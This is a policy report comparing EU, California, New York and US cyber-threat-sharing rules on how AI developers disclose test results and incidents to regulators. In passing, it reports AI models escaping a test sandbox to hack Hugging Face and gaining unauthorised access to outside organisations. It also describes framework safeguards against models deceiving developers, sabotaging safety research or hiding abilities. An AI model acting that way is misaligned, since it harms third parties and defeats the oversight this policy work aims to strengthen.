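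An authority that receives information in confidence may have to consult the national authority it came from before disclosing it. The Act's wording leaves unclear whether this applies to all such information or only where certain police, border and asylum systems are involved. In either case the duty is only to consult, so the originating authority cannot veto disclosure.

The Commission and member states may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Because AISI is not a regulator, it probably could not receive the AI Office's confidential files under this provision, even if Britain and the EU signed such an arrangement. An independent AI regulator of the kind British MPs have proposed probably could receive them.

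### Who decides whether something is a secret

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out how the European Commission will run formal proceedings against model developers. The Commission can require a company to mark the secrets in each document, justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted copy with a short description of what was removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not secret.

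Suppose the American developer marks the result of 48 in 400 as a business secret. If the Commission decides that the result is not secret, or that an overriding interest favours disclosure, it must tell the developer, which has a week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision to disclose the result on a date at least a week later, giving the developer time to go to court. This rule is more practical than a general instruction to respect trade secrets because it requires a specific claim and sets short deadlines.

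The procedure applies only once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, and is mainly meant to let an accused company see the evidence. It does not give the public a right to that evidence. For AI products it supervises itself, the AI Office must publish its decisions, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty, while taking account of confidential information. The Act does not seem to require the same for decisions about models, although the July regulation lets the Commission ask companies to mark secrets in its decisions in anticipation of publication.

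In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, had already refused to let a company make the final decision in a dispute about an individual's rights. Lawyers usually call the case Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after the credit-rating firm involved. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* recounts that a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving more detail, partly because it claimed its method was a trade secret.

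The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet the requirement by explaining how different personal data would have changed the result, which would often reveal less of its engineering than the formula.

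If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body "must balance the rights and interests at issue" and decide how much the person may see, according to the ruling as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The CJEU also held that national law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did (Lawyersweek, *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

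The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and concerns a person's right to information about a decision made about them. It gives neither the Austrian software firm nor the public a right to a model's test results, and it does not bind British courts, since Britain has left the EU. But Britain could easily adopt its method. The CJEU evidently saw no contradiction between protecting a trade secret and making its owner show it to an official. A British statute could require a developer that objects to disclosure to give the institute or a tribunal the exact passage and its reasons, and let that body decide.

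### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require changes and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure, or failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

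According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before testing a model. It may test either because the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. Under the July regulation, the Office can get the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and any level of access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests, which would make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions. AISI also tries to keep its test questions from developers.

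In urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market without first opening proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests had gone to more than thirty developers, with one set about safety and security and another about copyright and transparency.

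The safety questions followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by the broadcaster Euronews, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents at all. It might not cover them because it applies to models on the EU market, and a laboratory may be testing a version it has not released.

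A Commission spokesman was blunter in public, saying on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). None of these reports, the latest from 2 December, mentions a formal proceeding, an official test of a model or a fine.

The Hugging Face incident also shows how confidential reporting can leave legislators uninformed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. The notification may have come after the blog post, or it may have come first and stayed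 inside the AI Office, because Article 78 would normally keep its confidential contents from members of Parliament and OpenAI's customers.

### Binding commitments or guarded developers

The best argument for a single office is that developers cannot ignore its findings. If the AI Office's tests show that a safeguard fails, the Commission can require a better one. Article 93 also lets the developer of a model with systemic risk offer commitments, for instance to keep its agents off the open internet until it has fixed a fault. The Commission can make those commitments binding by decision and fine the developer for breaking them, whereas the Seoul commitments were never legally enforceable in Britain.

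A single office also wastes less evidence, because the people who ran the test can explain its conditions to the people preparing the case without first checking whether a statute allows it.

However, a developer that knows its statements may end up in a case file has good reason to let lawyers write them. The law can require the developer to produce test results, but it cannot easily make engineers volunteer untested suspicions, which are often what testers most need to hear. The Tony Blair Institute's paper kept testing separate from enforcement for much the same reason.

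Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers before the EU, found the AI Office's approach "very cooperative" until its powers took effect. Mätzler regards the August requests as a change of expectations. Their title, "Simple request for information", is ambiguous. Under the rules for AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not mislead if it answers. Article 101, on fines for model developers, makes no such distinction. A cautious company would probably treat the request as compulsory and have its lawyers check every sentence of its answer.

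Confidentiality can reduce this caution but not remove it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues for confidential disclosure to authorities, citing EU competition cases in which only a few named people may read the sensitive documents. The July regulation similarly restricts unredacted files to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. This reassures a developer who fears that a rival will see its secrets, but not one who fears the AI Office itself.

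The Digital Omnibus also lets officials use information that the AI Office collects in supervising AI products only for the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes include enforcement, so the limit does not protect companies from fines under the Act. A recital, which explains the law without binding anyone, adds that officials may use the information to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the company agrees. A company that revealed a fault in its search engine's AI could try to stop the team responsible for search engines from using the evidence. Few companies would agree to have their own documents used against them, so requiring consent gives up some of the benefit of having both teams in the Commission.

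After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell whether the AI Office will gain more information by compelling companies to disclose it than it loses because they become less candid. The early evidence slightly favours compulsion, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents and the AI Office found them inadequate. However, this is the AI Office's own judgement, and the companies might have written fuller accounts for a body that could not fine them. A better test will come when the AI Office first asks to examine an unreleased or newly released model, and the developer must choose whether to offer its engineers' help or only the access specified in the AI Office's decision.

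## California and New York: published commitments that the state can enforce

California and New York have passed laws that make an AI company's own safety promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its test results whenever it releases a model. Neither law sets up a state laboratory to test models. Enforcement therefore depends largely on outsiders comparing a company's promises with its reports, and no British regulator could act on the same comparison.

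### Compliance before the laws

Researchers who tried to check whether companies kept their promises had only what the companies chose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight commitments that sixteen companies had made to the American government, beginning in July 2023, on matters such as testing, security and sharing information about risks. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for answers. Two of them scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

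Four of the questions concerned information sharing. All sixteen companies belonged to a forum for this, because all had joined a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. Nine could show that they shared information with other companies, and seven could show that a forum they belonged to passed on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with a government, both through agreements that let the American institute test their models.

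A company could score low without breaking its word. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that privately briefed officials every week would have scored zero for sharing information with government. But the study does show that for fourteen of the sixteen companies, the public could not tell whether they had told any government anything in confidence, nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed.

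In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the frameworks in which twelve companies had published their safety commitments after the Seoul summit. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of holding such a young industry to nuclear power's standards may not be the only reason for the low scores.

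This study also uses only public documents, and it measures written promises, not conduct. Its most useful finding for a regulator is that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those promises hard to break. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, regularly grades nine leading AI companies. Its latest index, in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

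### What a large developer must publish in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Staff of a California Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch". The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law. Most of its duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. The California Department of Technology explains on its website that it must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

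Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risks of using its models internally. The law lists these topics but leaves the content to the company. The company may later weaken a commitment if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

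The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. The law does not cover a model that gives inconsistent advice on loans or marks down job applicants who took a career break, however many people it harms.

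A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside testers, and any other steps the company took to follow its framework. If this rule had applied in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used enough computing power to qualify, Google would have had to publish its account of the model's safety tests by the release date instead of weeks later.

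A developer's framework and release report are much more useful when read together. Suppose the framework says that the developer won't release a model that solves more than 20% of a set of virus-engineering problems unless its misuse filter blocks at least 95% of harmful requests in tests. The release report says that the new model solved 31% of the problems and the filter blocked 88% of the requests. Anyone who reads both documents can see the breach without access to the model or the company's secrets. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the same figures would be weak evidence of a breach.

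Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), the state attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties if it fails to follow its own framework, publish a required document or report an incident. The attorney general can also sue a company that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Nobody else can sue for these penalties.

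The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% in the EU. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a safeguard missing for a hundred days might be one violation or a hundred. Stelling and colleagues also noted that it is legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework. For a large company, the publicity of a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

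### Redactions

A developer may remove material from its published documents if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

The only commercial information that California's exceptions cover is trade secrets, while the Seoul commitments and the EU's code exempt a wider range, so a company would find it harder in California to remove a test score merely because it was embarrassing. It could still withhold a working attack on a filter under the separate exception for public safety.

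The company initially decides what to remove, and no official checks that decision. Unlike the EU's AI Office, California's officials do not routinely receive the full text. The duty to keep the full text bars a company from destroying it before anyone asks for it. This matters mainly in an investigation, when the attorney general could presumably demand the text and argue in court that the company had removed too much.

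Britain could easily copy the rule that developers must give a reason for each redaction. Developers would probably redact less, and the institute could use the reasons to decide which redactions to challenge. The main weakness is that a company can describe a redaction so vaguely ("technical details of safeguards") that nobody can tell whether it was justified.

### Reports that only officials see

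California's law also requires some reports that the public never sees. A developer must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

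These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so officials can refuse requests for them without showing harm. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The emergency office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first, but the company cannot block them from sharing a report. The list of recipients does not include the hospitals and banks that use the model, or foreign bodies such as AISI. This power also does not cover the summaries of internal risk, which may contain the earliest warnings.

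From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. The report could reveal a trend, but it won't show customers which product to worry about. Readers may still be able to guess which companies were involved, because so few train models this large.

The attorney general could also learn of a missing safeguard from the employee responsible for installing it. A developer may not punish staff who manage these risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. It also may not use a confidentiality agreement to stop them.

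In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to KQED, the law did not require OpenAI to report this because nobody had died or been injured, the damage was not catastrophic, and the models were taking part in a safety evaluation. The last reason is debatable. The law's definition of a reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and excludes such behaviour only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would escape. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, but would still have to show that the models had used deception.

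OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. But a less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, then asked California a year later to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. The head of a firm that sells AI control systems told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might still be necessary. If California adopted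 the idea, it would still need to decide who should be told about any incidents detected.

### New York's version

New York enacted its own law, the RAISE Act, in two stages. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025) and a heavily amended final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date, so the law was not yet in force in early December 2026.

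The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its redaction rules. It differs mainly in who receives the reports and how quickly.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
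| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| May officials pass on summaries of internal risk? | Not on the list | Yes, to other government bodies |
| Officials' duty to consider trade secrets before sharing | Must "strongly consider" | May consider |
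| Annual incident reports begin | 2027 | 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

The Department of Financial Services supervises the state's banks and insurers, so its new AI office will work for the same superintendent as the bank inspectors. If a developer reports that one of its models has escaped control, the office could alert those inspectors without first finding a statute that lets it share the report with another agency. None of the other laws discussed so far puts incident reports about advanced models so close to a sector regulator. Health and energy regulators, however, would still receive such reports only at the office's discretion.

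The office can also make rules, which California's emergency office can do only for limited purposes. It can require companies to send it their frameworks, provide more information after an incident, or publish more. In principle, it could use this power to cover near misses like the Hugging Face hack. Large developers pay the office's running costs and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file it.

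New York's original Act would have let the attorney general read a company's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version follows California and only requires the company to keep the full text. With routine access, an official might notice an unjustified redaction before any harm occurred. The new office might be able to restore some of that access through its rules, though a company would probably argue that the legislature had deliberately removed it.

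Illinois has since passed a law on frameworks and incident reports too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi points out in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out its own law could influence other governments.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI in place of fifty different state laws (Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws, but it cannot repeal them. That normally takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

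In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives proposed a draft bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

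Neither draft had displaced the California or New York law by early December 2026. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and were due to take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differing state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard could follow. Companies may also bring constitutional challenges to disclosure laws.

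SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own, even if the federal rule does not require reports to the state. A company could then comply by reporting only to the federal government, and California might never learn of the incident. New York's law avoids this by requiring the company to send the state a copy at the same time. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in a defence contract might override a duty to publish.

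### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of release that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity.

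Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, and SB 53 made that unlawful.

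OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on tests it believed were reasonable substitutes.

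The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety campaign group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

SB 53 lets a company change its framework, but a material change must appear in a modified framework with a justification. If OpenAI's clarification narrowed its promise in a separate document, the attorney general could also argue that OpenAI had changed its framework without following this procedure. OpenAI would answer that it had only explained what the promise always meant. A court would probably start with the framework's wording on the day of release, and if that wording was ambiguous, the outcome would be hard to predict.

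Another possible defence for OpenAI was that a precautionary label creates no duty. In the safety report, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. However, OpenAI also wrote that treating the model as High had activated the associated safeguards, which makes the defence harder to argue. The law could also discourage caution, because a developer that expected a lawsuit whenever it labelled a model High might wait for certainty before using the label.

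The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI safety laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The allegation remains unproven, but a small outside group was able to make a specific legal complaint within days, using only OpenAI's published documents and statements. The parliamentarians who accused Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro had no comparable law to cite.

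The dispute returned after the Hugging Face hack. Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the models involved had reached Critical, the level at which, under its framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The models had also worked alone for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's condition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI did not say whether it considered them Critical. The head of the Midas Project acknowledged that the threshold was open to dispute, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models exploited might not have been severe enough.

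In California, OpenAI can choose what to promise in the framework but must keep each promise while it is in effect. Nolan's July article is therefore only partly right to describe the framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. In August the company said that a new model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work on the model. Only OpenAI has the details needed to tell whether this pause amounts to halting development.

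The July incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because it involved two other models, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and one that was still unreleased. It does suggest that a framework should specify in advance which test determines whether a model has long-range autonomy, since models can gain an ability within months.

### What an official finding would have added

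To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to show that the promise applied and that OpenAI broke it. An AI safety institute could have helped with some of the evidence.

| Point in dispute | Public evidence in February 2026 | What an institute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Did the promise apply to High cyber risk alone? | The wording of the framework | Nothing, since this is a matter of interpretation |
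| Had the model reached High? | OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution | Independent results on hacking tasks |
| Could it work alone for long periods? | OpenAI's substitute tests, and an earlier model's benchmark scores | Independent results on long tasks |
| Were the safeguards missing? | OpenAI's safety report | A check of the safeguards, if the company gave access |

Suppose an institute had given the model 50 programming jobs that would each take a skilled engineer two days, and the model had finished 31 without help. On the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general would not need this result, because High cyber risk alone was enough. On OpenAI's reading, it would be the most important evidence in the case, but OpenAI could still reply that its framework set no threshold for autonomy and that the institute could not set one on its behalf.

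An official test is most useful when a company's published figures look satisfactory. In the earlier example, the developer reported that its filter blocked 88% of harmful requests, so the breach was obvious. If it had reported 96%, its documents would have matched its promise, and no member of the public could have shown otherwise. If an institute then tried the same requests and found that the filter blocked only 70%, the attorney general would have a reason to demand the company's records. Those records might reveal an honest difference in method, a change to the filter after testing, or a false statement.

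The attorney general would need the requests, or at least enough detail to repeat the test. A customer would need only the model's name, the two percentages and the date, so the institute would not have to publish the requests. The developer could hardly call the institute's percentage a trade secret after publishing its own.

Neither state's law provides a regular channel for such a finding. California requires developers to state in each release report how far outside testers, presumably including AISI, were involved, but the developer writes the summary. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the emergency office, but a weak filter doesn't count as one. AISI could publish its result, where the attorney general could see it. A British gateway like the overseas ones in the Enterprise Act might also let AISI send the attorney general the details in confidence, because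 the attorney general enforces the law.

Parliament could require developers that sell advanced models in Britain to publish a framework and follow it, and make a named regulator responsible for enforcement. This would give the institute a British regulator to share its findings with, and give that regulator the statutory function that a disclosure gateway modelled on the Enterprise Act needs.

SB 53's worst incentive is that it encourages vague promises, because it punishes a company only for breaking a precise one. To avoid copying this, a British version would have to require each framework to specify which tests, and which results on them, trigger a safeguard. Companies would object that the science is too immature for fixed thresholds, and for some risks they would be right. For those risks, the law could let a company choose its own test if it published its choice and the pass mark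 beforehand.

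## Cyber-threat sharing that is shielded from regulators

California's attorney general can use a developer's own published documents to sue it. Computer security laws often take the opposite approach. When a company tells the government more than it has to, they bar regulators from using that information against it. If this protection leads companies to share much more, then giving regulators the institute's evidence, as the 2024 proposal recommends, could mean that companies give the institute less evidence.

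### The American Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to settle doubts about whether companies could lawfully tell others how hackers had attacked them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act lets the federal government collect and distribute such information and lets companies share it with the government and each other, but does not require anyone to share it.

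Suppose an intruder gets into a hospital's network through an account protected only by a password, then copies files to a server abroad. The Act deals with the hospital's report of the intrusion in five steps.

1. The hospital may share "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details that identify an attack or a weakness. The server's address and the intruder's way in both qualify. The hospital must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat, such as patients' names.
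2. Nobody can successfully sue the hospital for sharing these details if it followed the Act's rules. When it reports to the federal government, that usually means using a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. Patients can still sue over the break-in itself.
3. Public-records laws do not apply to the report, so a journalist cannot obtain it by request.
4. The hospital keeps any trade-secret protection or legal privilege it had. Without this rule, an opponent in court might argue that the hospital had given up a secret by telling the government.
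5. Federal, state and local authorities may not use the report to regulate the hospital's lawful activities, including by bringing an enforcement case.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the protection against lawsuits extends to antitrust law. Competing hospitals can therefore compare attacks without risking a charge of collusion.

The bar on regulatory use has exceptions. An authority responsible for cyber security may draw on such reports when it writes or implements general rules, such as one requiring a second check at login. Prosecutors may use them against certain serious crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The bar also protects only "lawful" activity, so if a binding rule already required the second check, a regulator could argue that the hospital had acted unlawfully and that the bar did not apply.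 Finally, the bar covers only the report, so an inspector who finds the weak login on a routine visit can still act on it.

If an AI statute copied the American clause, the word "lawful" would mean that the bar protects a developer that breaks a voluntary safety commitment, like those made at Seoul, because doing so breaks no law. Yet under the 2024 proposal, regulators were meant to pursue these breaches. The bar might not protect a developer that breaks a framework it is legally required to follow, as in California.

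The Act's definitions also predate modern AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call that the definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison would be harder to fit into the definitions, because it doesn't break into a computer system.

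### Two lapses and a December deadline

The Act's protections expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived them on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a renewal that ran through September and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Another temporary measure then extended the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

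On 8 December, three days before the protections were due to expire, the House received a bill to extend them again. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) describes the bill as part of a package to keep the government open.

Most legislators want a long renewal of the Act, but it has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support one only if it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The June draft bill to override state AI laws would also have extended the Act through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). If a British shield had an expiry date, legislators could likewise use its renewal to bargain for unrelated measures.

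### Whether the protection increased sharing

Under the Act, Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that sends threat details directly between computers. Its use fell sharply while the legal protection stayed the same. teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report* reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and FedScoop reports that the number of indicators shared fell by 93%.

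The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, traced the fall to practical problems. One federal partner had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about transferring its data, and the agency in charge had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The two figures may therefore be weak evidence of companies' fear of regulators, but they do show that generous legal protection can't keep a poorly run system going.

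DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had added participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress in improving the quality of the information shared. Few participants submitted indicators, and most only read them. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) concluded that the agency was meeting the Act's requirements but had no final plan for the system's future.

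Agencies were also reluctant to pass on what companies had given them, according to a review by several inspectors general that Mondaq summarises, though the review judged that sharing worked overall. Some agencies shared only within the federal government or with the industry they oversaw, and many found it hard to put classified information into a form companies could read. British officials described similar problems with their own information-sharing gateways to the Law Commission.

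The lapse in autumn 2025 is a better test, because the protection disappeared for six weeks while the threats continued. Paubox reported that Errol Weiss, security chief of a group through which health organisations share threat information, said the lapse had almost no effect on its members' sharing. Daniel had not seen "too much change" a year after the original expiry, and Computer Weekly also judged the effect limited. Weiss and Daniel both want Congress to renew the Act, so they had good reason to report a sharp fall if they had seen one.

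However, six weeks is short, and companies may have guessed that Congress would restore the protection retroactively, as it did. Both men also speak for organisations whose members were already used to sharing. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers, an effect that existing members' experience wouldn't show.

### The British promise of confidentiality

Britain has a similar arrangement without a statute. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps organisations recover from attacks, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine them for poor security. A hacked company may therefore hesitate to ask the NCSC for help. Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU* reports that the law firm's clients sometimes ask whether the NCSC will tell the ICO.

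In 2019 the NCSC publicly promised not to pass on confidential details of an attack without the affected organisation's consent. It hoped to encourage more victims to come forward, according to Mondaq's *UK Government's National Cyber Security Centre Confirms It Will Not Share* (2019). The NCSC repeated the promise in a memorandum of understanding in September 2023. Inside Privacy quotes the main condition, which is that the NCSC will not share such information "unless it has the consent of the organisation to do so". The National Crime Agency later made a nearly identical promise.

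The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) notes that, under the memorandum, the NCSC will not give an opinion on whether an organisation must report an incident to the ICO. The NCSC will remind the organisation to consider its legal duties. The ICO lets victims deal with the emergency first and may reduce a fine for those that cooperate with the NCSC. According to Edgar, the ICO also sends the NCSC anonymised totals and details of nationally significant incidents.

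The ICO can accept this arrangement because it doesn't rely on the NCSC to learn of breaches. Data protection law requires organisations themselves to tell the ICO about personal data breaches that put people at risk, normally within 72 hours, even if they are getting confidential help from the NCSC.

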